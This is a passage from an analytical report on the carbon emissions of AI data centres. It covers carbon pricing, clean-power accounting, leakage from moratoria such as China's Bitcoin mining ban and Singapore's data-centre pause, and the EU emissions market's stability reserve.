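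Free permits can also weaken the price. China's national market has given power plants free permits in proportion to the electricity they generate. Suppose a coal plant emits 0.93 tonnes per megawatt-hour and receives permits for 0.90. At $10 a tonne, it pays 30 cents per megawatt-hour instead of $9.30. The owner gains by making the plant slightly more efficient, but wind power gets almost no advantage over it. The free permits act like the rebate in the Clean Cloud Act. In the European Union, by contrast, most power plants must buy their permits.

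### What models of the power supply find

*Power Hungry* is the best-known attempt to model AI's growth under different energy policies. Bogmans and colleagues used a model of the world economy with 25 regions and 36 industries. They raised the productivity of the computing industry until its electricity use matched forecasts for 2030. In the model, under current policies, the AI boom raised American electricity supply in 2030 by 8 per cent and added 1.7 billion tonnes of greenhouse gases worldwide between 2025 and 2030.

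A second run of the model added feed-in tariffs, which guarantee wind and solar farms a favourable price. The added emissions fell by 24 per cent, to 1.3 billion tonnes. The model held total electricity supply the same in both runs, so the whole reduction came from changing the mix of power plants. In the United States, wind and solar replaced 58 terawatt-hours of other power, mostly gas, in 2030.

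The result supports the idea that policy can cut AI's emissions without reducing computing, but it doesn't estimate the effect of a carbon price. The tariffs cost governments 0.3 to 0.6 per cent of GDP, whereas a carbon price would raise money. The model also leaves out on-site turbines, because every new power plant in it must connect to the grid. If wind and solar grow slowly and grid companies invest no more than they would have without AI, American electricity prices rise by 8.6 per cent instead of 0.9. Grid capacity matters more than the supply of wind and solar, and a carbon price does little to get power lines built faster.

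*Data Center Power Play* (2026), by the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, also models subsidies. Without stronger policies, the fossil power used by data centres would raise the annual emissions of American power plants by 19 to 29 per cent by 2035. Restoring federal tax credits for clean energy would reduce those plants' emissions by 33 per cent between 2026 and 2035, even if data centres' demand more than doubled.

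By Utility Dive's figures, the tax credit can lower the cost of solar power from $40 to $16 per megawatt-hour. For a developer choosing between solar and gas, a carbon price of roughly $60 a tonne would make the same difference by adding $24 to the cost of gas power. Unlike a carbon price, though, a tax credit makes electricity cheaper and gives utilities no reason to prefer gas to coal. Still, the models suggest that the power supply responds to cost differences about as large as a moderate carbon price would create.

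### Clean power that companies buy voluntarily

Large technology companies already pay for clean power without a carbon price. In 2024 Microsoft signed a 20-year contract for power from a reactor at Three Mile Island that its owner is restarting. These deals suggest that companies care about emissions or their reputations, and sometimes that clean plants are the only large supply available.

AI companies also care about price. Thorbecke estimates that the stock-market values of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft have each risen by at least $500 billion more than expected since ChatGPT's launch, yet these companies still bargain hard over electricity and threaten to build elsewhere if they dislike a utility's terms. That counts against the claim that they will pay anything for power. But bargaining takes little time, so it doesn't show that they would wait a year to save the same money.

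Some companies also charge themselves for carbon. Microsoft has billed its divisions for their emissions since 2012, and has spent much of the money on renewable power and carbon offsets. The fee was $15 a tonne in 2020. Microsoft reported that its emissions rose by about 23 per cent between 2020 and 2024, while its energy use rose by 168 per cent. A $15 fee adds only $6 to the cost of a megawatt-hour of gas power, so these results are a poor guide to the effect of a higher price. They also don't show what Microsoft would have done without the fee.

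Companies' claims of clean power often differ greatly from the local power supply. *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* (2026) attributes 45 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year to the largest American sites, based on the power plants around them. Many of the sites' owners describe themselves as carbon-neutral. Thorbecke similarly criticizes Google's estimate that a typical Gemini prompt causes 0.03 grams of emissions, because it includes credit for clean power bought elsewhere. If gas plants supplied the prompt's 0.24 watt-hours, the figure would be about 0.1 grams.

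Neither accounting method shows how much the purchases achieve. The local method leaves out a wind farm that exists only because a technology company agreed to buy its power, while the companies' method may count one that would have existed anyway. *Data, power and emissions*, by Bonfiglioli, Crinò and colleagues, studies 11,500 American power plants from 2002 to 2022 and finds that those closer to data centres relied more on non-renewable sources. This is reason to doubt that voluntary purchases have cleaned up the local supply, although most of the period was before the recent AI boom.

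### Yearly or hourly matching

Most clean-power claims rely on yearly matching, which the Clean Cloud Act would stop accepting in 2028. Suppose a 100-megawatt data centre uses 2,400 megawatt-hours a day and buys the output of a solar farm that generates the same amount in eight hours. The data centre uses 800 megawatt-hours during that time, and the other 1,600 go to the grid. For the rest of the day, it draws 1,600 megawatt-hours from gas plants, which emit 640 tonnes of carbon dioxide. The company would report no emissions under yearly matching but 640 tonnes under hourly matching.

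If the surplus solar power replaces gas power elsewhere, it prevents 640 tonnes of emissions and the yearly result is reasonable. On a grid that already has more midday solar power than it can use, it prevents no emissions. Amazon and Meta have supported accounting based on the emissions a purchase avoids, while Google aims to match its electricity use with clean power every hour by 2030. In October 2025 the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, whose standards most large companies follow, proposed requiring hourly matching.

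*Certificates without Electrons?* (Golden, Balasubramanian and Balasubramanian, 2026) calls this mismatch a "timing wedge" and models three ways to buy clean power. A company can buy certificates separately from the electricity, sign a long contract with a wind or solar farm, or build clean generation and storage at its own site. In the model, separate certificates lead to almost no new clean plants. On-site generation with storage leads to the most, because the developer no longer has to worry about its future income.

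They then compared areas around AI developers' data centres with similar areas before and after the release of large models. Nearby fossil-fuel generation rose by hundreds of gigawatt-hours, and wholesale prices rose by up to 25 per cent in the worst-affected zone. Release dates are a rough guide to when a data centre is busy, because training happens earlier and companies rarely say where it took place. Data centres with on-site generation had better effects on local power quality, but this doesn't show that on-site generation reduces emissions, because a gas turbine can steady the supply as well as a battery can.

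A carbon price on power plants avoids most of the dispute over which electricity belongs to whom. The owner of a gas plant that runs at night pays for every tonne of carbon dioxide it emits, whatever clean-energy certificates its customers hold. Data centre operators then have a reason to buy batteries or night-time clean power if these cost less than the charge.

### How to test it

The most direct evidence would come from comparing the power choices of new data centres inside and outside carbon markets. Virginia's return to the Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative is a good opportunity to do this. Researchers could record each new Virginia site's power plans at the time it applied for permits and compare them with those of sites in nearby states without a carbon price. They would need the size of any on-site turbines, the length and price of power contracts, and the expected wait for a grid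 connection. Epoch AI's database of large sites, which draws on permits and satellite images, would be a useful starting point.

Researchers making the comparison would have to allow for other differences, such as Virginia's clean-energy laws, tax breaks and access to gas pipelines. They should also separate sites where companies chose the power supply before the state rejoined the carbon market from sites where they chose it afterwards. The permit price may be too low for researchers to learn much about how companies would respond to a price of $190 a tonne.

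A utility could test higher prices more quickly. It could offer new data centres a choice between gas power now and clean power six months later, and vary the discount on the clean power between otherwise similar customers. A discount of $20 per megawatt-hour would correspond to a $50 carbon price, and a discount of $76 to a $190 carbon price. If nobody accepted the smaller discount but many accepted the larger one, a $50 carbon price would be too low to persuade companies to wait for clean power, and $190 might be enough.

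## Do limits in one place move emissions elsewhere?

A company that wants to avoid Virginia's carbon price can build in West Virginia, and one turned away by New York can try Pennsylvania. When a rule causes emissions to rise outside the area it covers, economists call the increase leakage. The leakage rate is that increase divided by the fall in emissions inside the area. At 100 per cent the rule has only moved emissions, and above that it has increased the total.

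For a limit on data centres, the rate is

**leakage rate = m × (e_out ÷ e_in)**

Here m is the share of the blocked electricity use that reappears elsewhere, and e_in and e_out are the marginal emissions per kilowatt-hour inside and outside the area the rule covers. Suppose a moratorium blocks a 100-megawatt site that would have run on gas power, preventing 350,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions a year. If the company builds the same site where coal plants supply the extra power, emissions there rise by 815,000 tonnes a year, a leakage rate of 233 per cent.

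| Marginal power inside the limit | Marginal power outside | Share that must move before total emissions rise |
|---|---|---|
| Gas (400 g/kWh) | Gas (400 g/kWh) | cannot happen |
| Gas (400 g/kWh) | Half coal, half gas (665 g/kWh) | 60% |
| Gas (400 g/kWh) | Coal (930 g/kWh) | 43% |
| Mostly clean (50 g/kWh) | Gas (400 g/kWh) | 12.5% |

Limits in clean places are therefore the riskiest, because even a little relocation can cancel the benefit.

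### Why computing can move, and what holds it back

A data centre's output travels through fibre-optic cable at almost no cost. Light covers 6,000 kilometres of fibre and returns in about 60 milliseconds, a delay that someone waiting several seconds for a chatbot's answer won't notice. Training is even less tied to a place. Faivre and Cen note that Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 15 trillion tokens. At roughly four bytes a token, that is 60 terabytes of text, which a 10-gigabit-per-second connection can copy in about 13 hours.

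*Carbon leakage in AI-driven data center growth?*, a study by the consultancy INFRAS for Germany's environment agency (Umweltbundesamt), describes a large share of AI operations and investment as geographically flexible. In the short term, companies can shift work to existing data centres where power is cheaper and dirtier, and in the long term they can build new ones there.

In the short term, a company's choice of where to run its computing work is sensitive to electricity costs because it has already paid for the chips. A carbon price of $50 a tonne would raise the cost of gas power by about a quarter from the $83 per megawatt-hour in Epoch AI's model. But a company can move work only if it has idle servers elsewhere, and few companies have many idle servers while computing is scarce.

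Other costs matter more than a carbon price in deciding where to build new sites. The same carbon price would cost a 1-gigawatt site $175 million a year. A 6 per cent sales tax on its $30 billion of computing hardware would cost $1.8 billion, or about ten years of carbon charges, so a state would attract developers much more by waiving that tax than by having no carbon price. A week's delay costs about $160 million by the earlier estimate, which favours whichever place can connect the site first.

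Other constraints are legal or technical. Voice assistants and factory controls need faster responses than text chatbots. European privacy law restricts transfers of personal data, and some countries require companies to keep certain data within their borders. American export controls limit where companies can install the best AI chips. Grid connections are also scarce in many of the places where displaced sites would otherwise go.

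A moderate carbon price should therefore cause few companies to move. A ban is different, because a company cannot pay to stay.

### China's ban on Bitcoin mining

Bitcoin miners are among the most mobile computer users. They have no local customers, can work wherever there is power and an internet connection, and can ship their machines in containers. In March 2021 Inner Mongolia became the first Chinese province to ban cryptocurrency mining on environmental grounds. Other provinces, including Sichuan and Xinjiang, followed in May and June.

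*Revisiting Bitcoin's carbon footprint* (de Vries, Gallersdörfer and colleagues, 2022) tracked where the miners went by using the internet addresses of miners in four "mining pools", whose members combine their computing and share the rewards. It matched each location to the local mix of power sources.

Before the crackdown, 44 per cent of mining took place in China, according to the pool data. By the start of July, the network's computing power had fallen 45 per cent from its May level, which suggests that most Chinese machines had stopped. Many were soon running again, mainly in Kazakhstan and the United States. De Vries and colleagues estimated that by August the network was drawing 13.4 gigawatts, about as much as in May.

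| Power used by the Bitcoin network | 2020 average | August 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Renewable share | 41.6% | 25.1% |
| Gas share | 15% | 30.8% |
| Carbon intensity | 478 g/kWh | 558 g/kWh |

The 17 per cent rise in carbon intensity happened mainly because Chinese miners lost access to the cheap hydropower they used to move to Sichuan and Yunnan for each wet season, and because many of them then relied on coal plants in Kazakhstan that were less efficient than China's. Texas, Kentucky and Georgia hosted the most mining of the American states, and all three had courted miners with tax breaks, according to *Bitcoin carbon emissions rise* (2022).

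At August's power demand, the higher intensity adds about 9 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, bringing the total to 65 million. If these figures are right, the leakage rate was above 100 per cent.

They may be wrong, because de Vries and colleagues used average emissions. If power from Sichuan's dams replaced coal power elsewhere in China after the miners left, the ban cut Chinese emissions by more than a calculation based on averages would show. If the dams had no other buyers in the wet season, the ban cut emissions by very little. Using averages can also understate emissions in the places where the miners moved. In New York, for example, where the grid's power is fairly clean on average, mining companies revived fossil-fuel plants that were no longer profitable.

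The location data are imperfect too. The four pools covered only 44 per cent of mining, and miners can disguise their location. The data showed a suspicious amount of mining in Germany and Ireland, and reassigning it to other countries raises the August figure to 574 grams. But the data roughly matched what happened when Kazakhstan's internet failed in January 2022. The network lost 15 per cent of its computing, and the pools had placed 18 per cent of mining in the country.

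August 2021 was also only two months after the last bans, so it may not represent where miners settled. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, which produced the maps, later estimated that China again had about a fifth of the world's mining in early 2022, so some miners had evidently hidden rather than left. The centre's emissions estimates are also lower. Cambridge Judge Business School's *A deep dive into Bitcoin's environmental impact* attributes 200 million tonnes to Bitcoin from its invention to September 2022, 92 per cent of it since 2018. That averages roughly 40 million tonnes a year since 2018, although the network used less power in the earlier years.

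The ban reduced Bitcoin mining only briefly. Stoll, Klaaßen and colleagues (2023) estimated the network's electricity demand at 15.4 gigawatts in March 2023, more than before the ban. Bitcoin is an extreme case because its software makes the puzzles easier when miners leave, so those who remain earn more and have a reason to expand. AI has no such mechanism, though a shortage would raise the price of computing and encourage construction elsewhere. AI companies also can't move as fast as miners, since their chips need specialised buildings that take a year or two to construct.

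### Singapore, Johor and Batam

Singapore's pause on new data centres from 2019 to 2022 is a closer parallel to today's moratoria. The government was concerned that data centres' energy use conflicted with its sustainability goals, according to Rajah & Tann Asia's *Rise of Johor as Data Centre Hub* (2024). Data centre development then grew quickly in Johor, the Malaysian state across a narrow strait. By February 2024, the market-research firm DC Byte (2024) counted more than 1,500 megawatts of capacity there, including sites that were under construction or only planned. Most of that capacity had been added in the previous three years.

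According to The Star's *Moody's Ratings* (2024), the credit-rating agency Moody's thought Malaysia had benefited directly from the pause. Moody's cited Microsoft's purchase of land in Johor and the roughly $3 billion that the operator GDS had invested in two sites. The Star's *Singapore unlikely to draw large data centre investments* (2024) describes a "rapid migration" to Johor and to Batam, a nearby Indonesian island.

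But the pause can explain only part of this growth. Singapore's data centres had a capacity of about 1,400 megawatts in 2024, after decades of construction. If Singapore had added 150 megawatts in each of the three years without the pause, that would have been 450 megawatts, less than a third of Johor's total.

The timing fits more than one explanation. EdgeProp dates the start of Malaysia's boom to the end of 2022, after Singapore had lifted the pause. Companies need time to buy land and plan buildings, so the boom could be a delayed effect of the pause. But ChatGPT also set off a worldwide rush to build at that time. And Singapore never fully reopened; EdgeProp reports a quota of 60 megawatts a year for new applications.

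Johor had other attractions. The chief executive of Yondr, which planned a 200-megawatt site there, cited "inherent land constraints" in neighbouring markets, according to iTnews Asia's *Singapore's new data centre rules may not fulfil local demand*. A site of that size would have been hard to fit into Singapore under any policy. Mallesons' *Navigating data centre opportunities across APAC* also lists lower costs and government incentives. DC Byte's *The Rise of Johor Bahru and Batam* describes a Singaporean strategy that encourages companies to combine an office in the city with facilities across the border.

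Singapore's pause on new data centres probably sped up some of Johor's growth and caused less than half of it. Even so, the pause could have raised total emissions, because Singapore generates nearly all its electricity from gas, while Malaysia and Indonesia also burn a lot of coal. If the extra power in Johor came half from coal and half from gas, total emissions would have risen if more than 60 per cent of the blocked computing moved there. Nobody has published a reliable estimate of how much did.

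### Why a cap can cancel a local saving

Leakage can also happen inside the area a climate policy covers. Suppose a government issues 100 permits a year, each for one tonne of carbon dioxide. The power plants that supply a data centre use 20 of them, and everyone else uses 80. Each permit costs $80, and every $2 rise in the price leads everyone else to use one permit fewer.

| | Data centre's power | Everyone else | Total | Permit price |
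|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 20 | 80 | 100 | $80 |
| Data centre saves 5 | 15 | 85 | 100 | $70 |
| Data centre adds 5 | 25 | 75 | 100 | $90 |

When the data centre saves power, its suppliers need five fewer permits, and the permit price falls until other companies, perhaps a steelworks or an airline, buy the spare ones. When the data centre expands, the price rises until others cut five tonnes. *Overlapping Climate Policies* (2021) puts this offset, called the waterbed effect, at 100 per cent under a fixed cap and zero under a simple carbon tax. With an $80 tax in place of the cap, everyone else would stay at 80 tonnes, so total emissions would fall to 95 tonnes if the data centre saved power and rise to 105 if it expanded.

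Under a fixed emissions cap, a strict PUE limit or a ban on data centres in one city does not reduce total emissions. Either could still reduce noise, water use or pressure on the local grid.

Beyond Fossil Fuels' *System Overload* (2025) argues that new data centres will significantly raise emissions in the European Union if fossil fuels supply part of their power. The group estimates that data centres' electricity demand could rise by up to 160 per cent by 2030 and their emissions eightfold (Desmarais, *Data centres could strain Europe's power supply by 2030, report warns*, 2025). Under a fixed emissions cap, however, other companies would have to offset that increase with equal cuts.

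### How the EU's reserve changes the result

The EU's cap is not fixed in this simple way. Since 2019 a "market stability reserve" has adjusted the supply of permits according to how many unused ones companies hold at the end of each year. European Commission's *Publication of the total number of allowances in circulation in 2025* (2026) sets out the current rules:

| Unused permits in the market | What the reserve does over 12 months |
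|---|---|
| More than 1,096 million | withholds 24% of that number from auctions |
| 833 to 1,096 million | withholds the excess over 833 million |
| 400 to 833 million | nothing |
| Fewer than 400 million | releases 100 million |

The EU then permanently cancels any permits the reserve holds above a limit, which has been 400 million since 2024. These cancellations have removed 3.2 billion permits, according to the European Parliament's *Market stability reserve for the EU Emissions Trading System (EU ETS)* (2026).

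At the end of 2025 the market had 1,023 million unused permits, so the reserve is withholding 190 million between September 2026 and August 2027. In this range, the reserve withholds one more permit for each extra one left unused. If data centres save enough power to leave five more permits unused, five more go into the reserve. If the reserve is over its limit, the EU cancels them, so total emissions fall by five tonnes and there is no waterbed effect.

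Conversely, a new data centre whose power needs five permits reduces the surplus, so the EU cancels five fewer permits and total emissions rise. Beyond Fossil Fuels' warning is therefore stronger than the simple example suggests, at least for now. *Revision of the EU ETS Market Stability Reserve* (2026), by the Dutch research consultancy CE Delft, projects that the surplus will fall to 833 million permits around 2030. After that, the reserve will stop taking in permits, and a saving will again mostly free permits for others.

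In April 2026 the European Commission proposed ending the cancellation of permits so that the reserve could release more when they become scarce. The Parliament and national governments agreed in October to keep cancellation but raise the limit to 700 million, according to The Brussels Times' *EU tightens carbon market rules but keeps controversial invalidation tool* (2026). The Parliament approved the deal on 24 November by 403 votes to 78, with 146 abstentions, as Votemap's *A higher threshold for cancelling allowances in the ETS reserve* reports. The old limit applies until the new one takes effect, three days after its official publication.

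A saving made now will last only if the reserve reaches 700 million permits. CE Delft estimated that without any cancellation from January 2027, the reserve would grow to about 800 million, within a range of 600 million to 1 billion. At the central estimate, the EU would cancel about 100 million permits, and extra savings would lead to extra cancellations. At the low end, it would cancel none, and the saved permits would return to the market from about 2035, so the saving would have postponed emissions instead of preventing them.

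A further proposal from July 2026 would make cancellation less likely. *Out of balance* (Graichen, Gores and colleagues, 2026) reports that the proposal would halve the 24 per cent intake rate from 2028. It would also lower the overall cap more slowly after 2030. If rising demand from AI pushes up permit prices and governments respond by loosening the cap, AI will have raised emissions in a way the example with 100 permits leaves out.

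Timing can reverse a policy's effect. The economists Bruninx and Ovaere warn that announcing the future closure of coal plants may increase total emissions. Companies that expect permits to be cheaper later save fewer of them now, so the surplus shrinks and the EU cancels fewer permits. An efficiency standard announced years in advance could have the same effect. By this logic, an expected AI boom in the 2030s could lower total emissions by leading companies to save more permits now.

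### How a carbon price leaks

A carbon price can move emissions elsewhere even if every data centre stays where it is, because electricity crosses borders. Virginia shares a regional power market with Pennsylvania, Ohio and West Virginia, none of which has a carbon price on power plants. A price of $50 a tonne would add $20 per megawatt-hour to the cost of gas power in Virginia and nothing in the other three states. Grid operators run the cheapest plants first, so some generation would move to those states. If a coal plant in West Virginia replaced a gas plant in Virginia, each tonne of emissions avoided in Virginia would add 2.3 tonnes in West Virginia.

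The permit cap does not prevent this, since it covers only plants in participating states. Transmission lines limit how much power can cross, and the effect would be smaller if an efficient gas plant replaced an old one. But judging Virginia's carbon price only by emissions from the state's own plants will overstate what the price achieves.

### Border charges

The usual remedy for emissions moving abroad is to charge imports for the carbon emitted in making them. The EU's Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism, which began charging in 2026, covers electricity, cement, iron and steel, aluminium, fertilisers and hydrogen, but not digital services.

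That leaves a gap for AI. If a data centre in Hungary buys coal power from Serbia, the border charge applies to the electricity. If the company builds the data centre in Serbia and sends the answers to Hungary, it pays no border charge. The EU could add computing to the list, but customs officers, who can inspect a shipment of steel, cannot tell where a chatbot's answer came from. The charge per answer would also be tiny, so billing each company once a year for all the computing it imports would make more sense.

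Even for the goods it covers, the mechanism will not apply in full for years, because the EU is still phasing out the free permits it gives to the industries that make them. Graichen and colleagues report that the July proposal would delay the full charge until 2038.

### Rules that follow the customer

A government could instead charge every company that sells AI services in its market for the emissions from the computing behind them, wherever it takes place. The EU already collects value-added tax on digital services based on where the customer lives. Unlike Yglesias's penalty, such a charge would apply to foreign sellers, and companies could not avoid it by moving their servers.

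Companies could avoid a European charge on emissions by changing which data centres serve their European customers. Suppose a company has two equal data centres, one using power that emits 50 grams per kilowatt-hour and the other 600 grams, and Europeans account for half its business. If both sites serve everyone, serving Europeans emits an average of 325 grams per kilowatt-hour. Once Europe imposes its charge, the company can send all European requests to the clean site and everyone else's to the dirty one. The emissions it reports to Europe fall by 85 per cent, but its total emissions stay the same.

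Regulators could block this by using the average intensity of all the company's computing, 325 grams in the example. The company could then reduce its bill only by lowering that average. But Europe would be charging for half the company's business, so the incentive to clean up would be half as strong as under a worldwide price. Regulators would also need trustworthy figures from data centres abroad, and the EU has struggled to get them even from those on its own territory.

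### Agreement among a few large hosts

Data centres are concentrated enough that a small group of governments could regulate most of them. The IEA estimates that the United States accounted for 45 per cent of data-centre electricity use in 2024, China for 25 per cent and Europe for 15 per cent. If those shares still held in 2025, data centres used about 412 TWh in these three places and 73 TWh in the rest of the world. Moving a tenth of the computing from these three places would require other countries to expand their data centres by more than half, which would be slow because chips and grid connections are scarce.

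The members would not need identical policies. They could agree on a minimum carbon price for the power that new data centres use, or on a common test for new clean supply, and each government could enforce it in its own way. But each government gains investment by staying out, as the American states that courted Bitcoin miners did. An agreement without the United States would leave out nearly half of the world's computing, and the country has no national carbon price to build on.

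### Measuring how mobile AI is

New York's moratorium offers the best chance to measure long-term leakage. Researchers could follow each project in the state's grid queue for several years and record whether the company waited, gave up or built elsewhere, and what power source any new site used. Developers often apply in several states for a single project, so a new site in Ohio would not count as leakage if the company had always intended to build it. Comparing the projects with similar ones waiting in states without a moratorium would help to show which moves the moratorium caused.

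For Singapore, researchers could compare Johor and Batam with Southeast Asian cities that had similar land and power costs but were too far away to absorb Singapore's demand. Growth common to all of them would reflect the general boom.

Only cloud companies hold the data needed to measure how readily computing moves between regions in the short term. A provider could offer randomly chosen customers a discount for letting it run their work in another region, and record how many accepted and for which tasks. If the discount equaled the carbon charge on the electricity, the results would show how much computing a carbon price might move. Researchers would also need the marginal emissions of both regions in the hours when the work moved, since moving work from an evening powered by gas to a windy night would cut emissions even if the work crossed a border.
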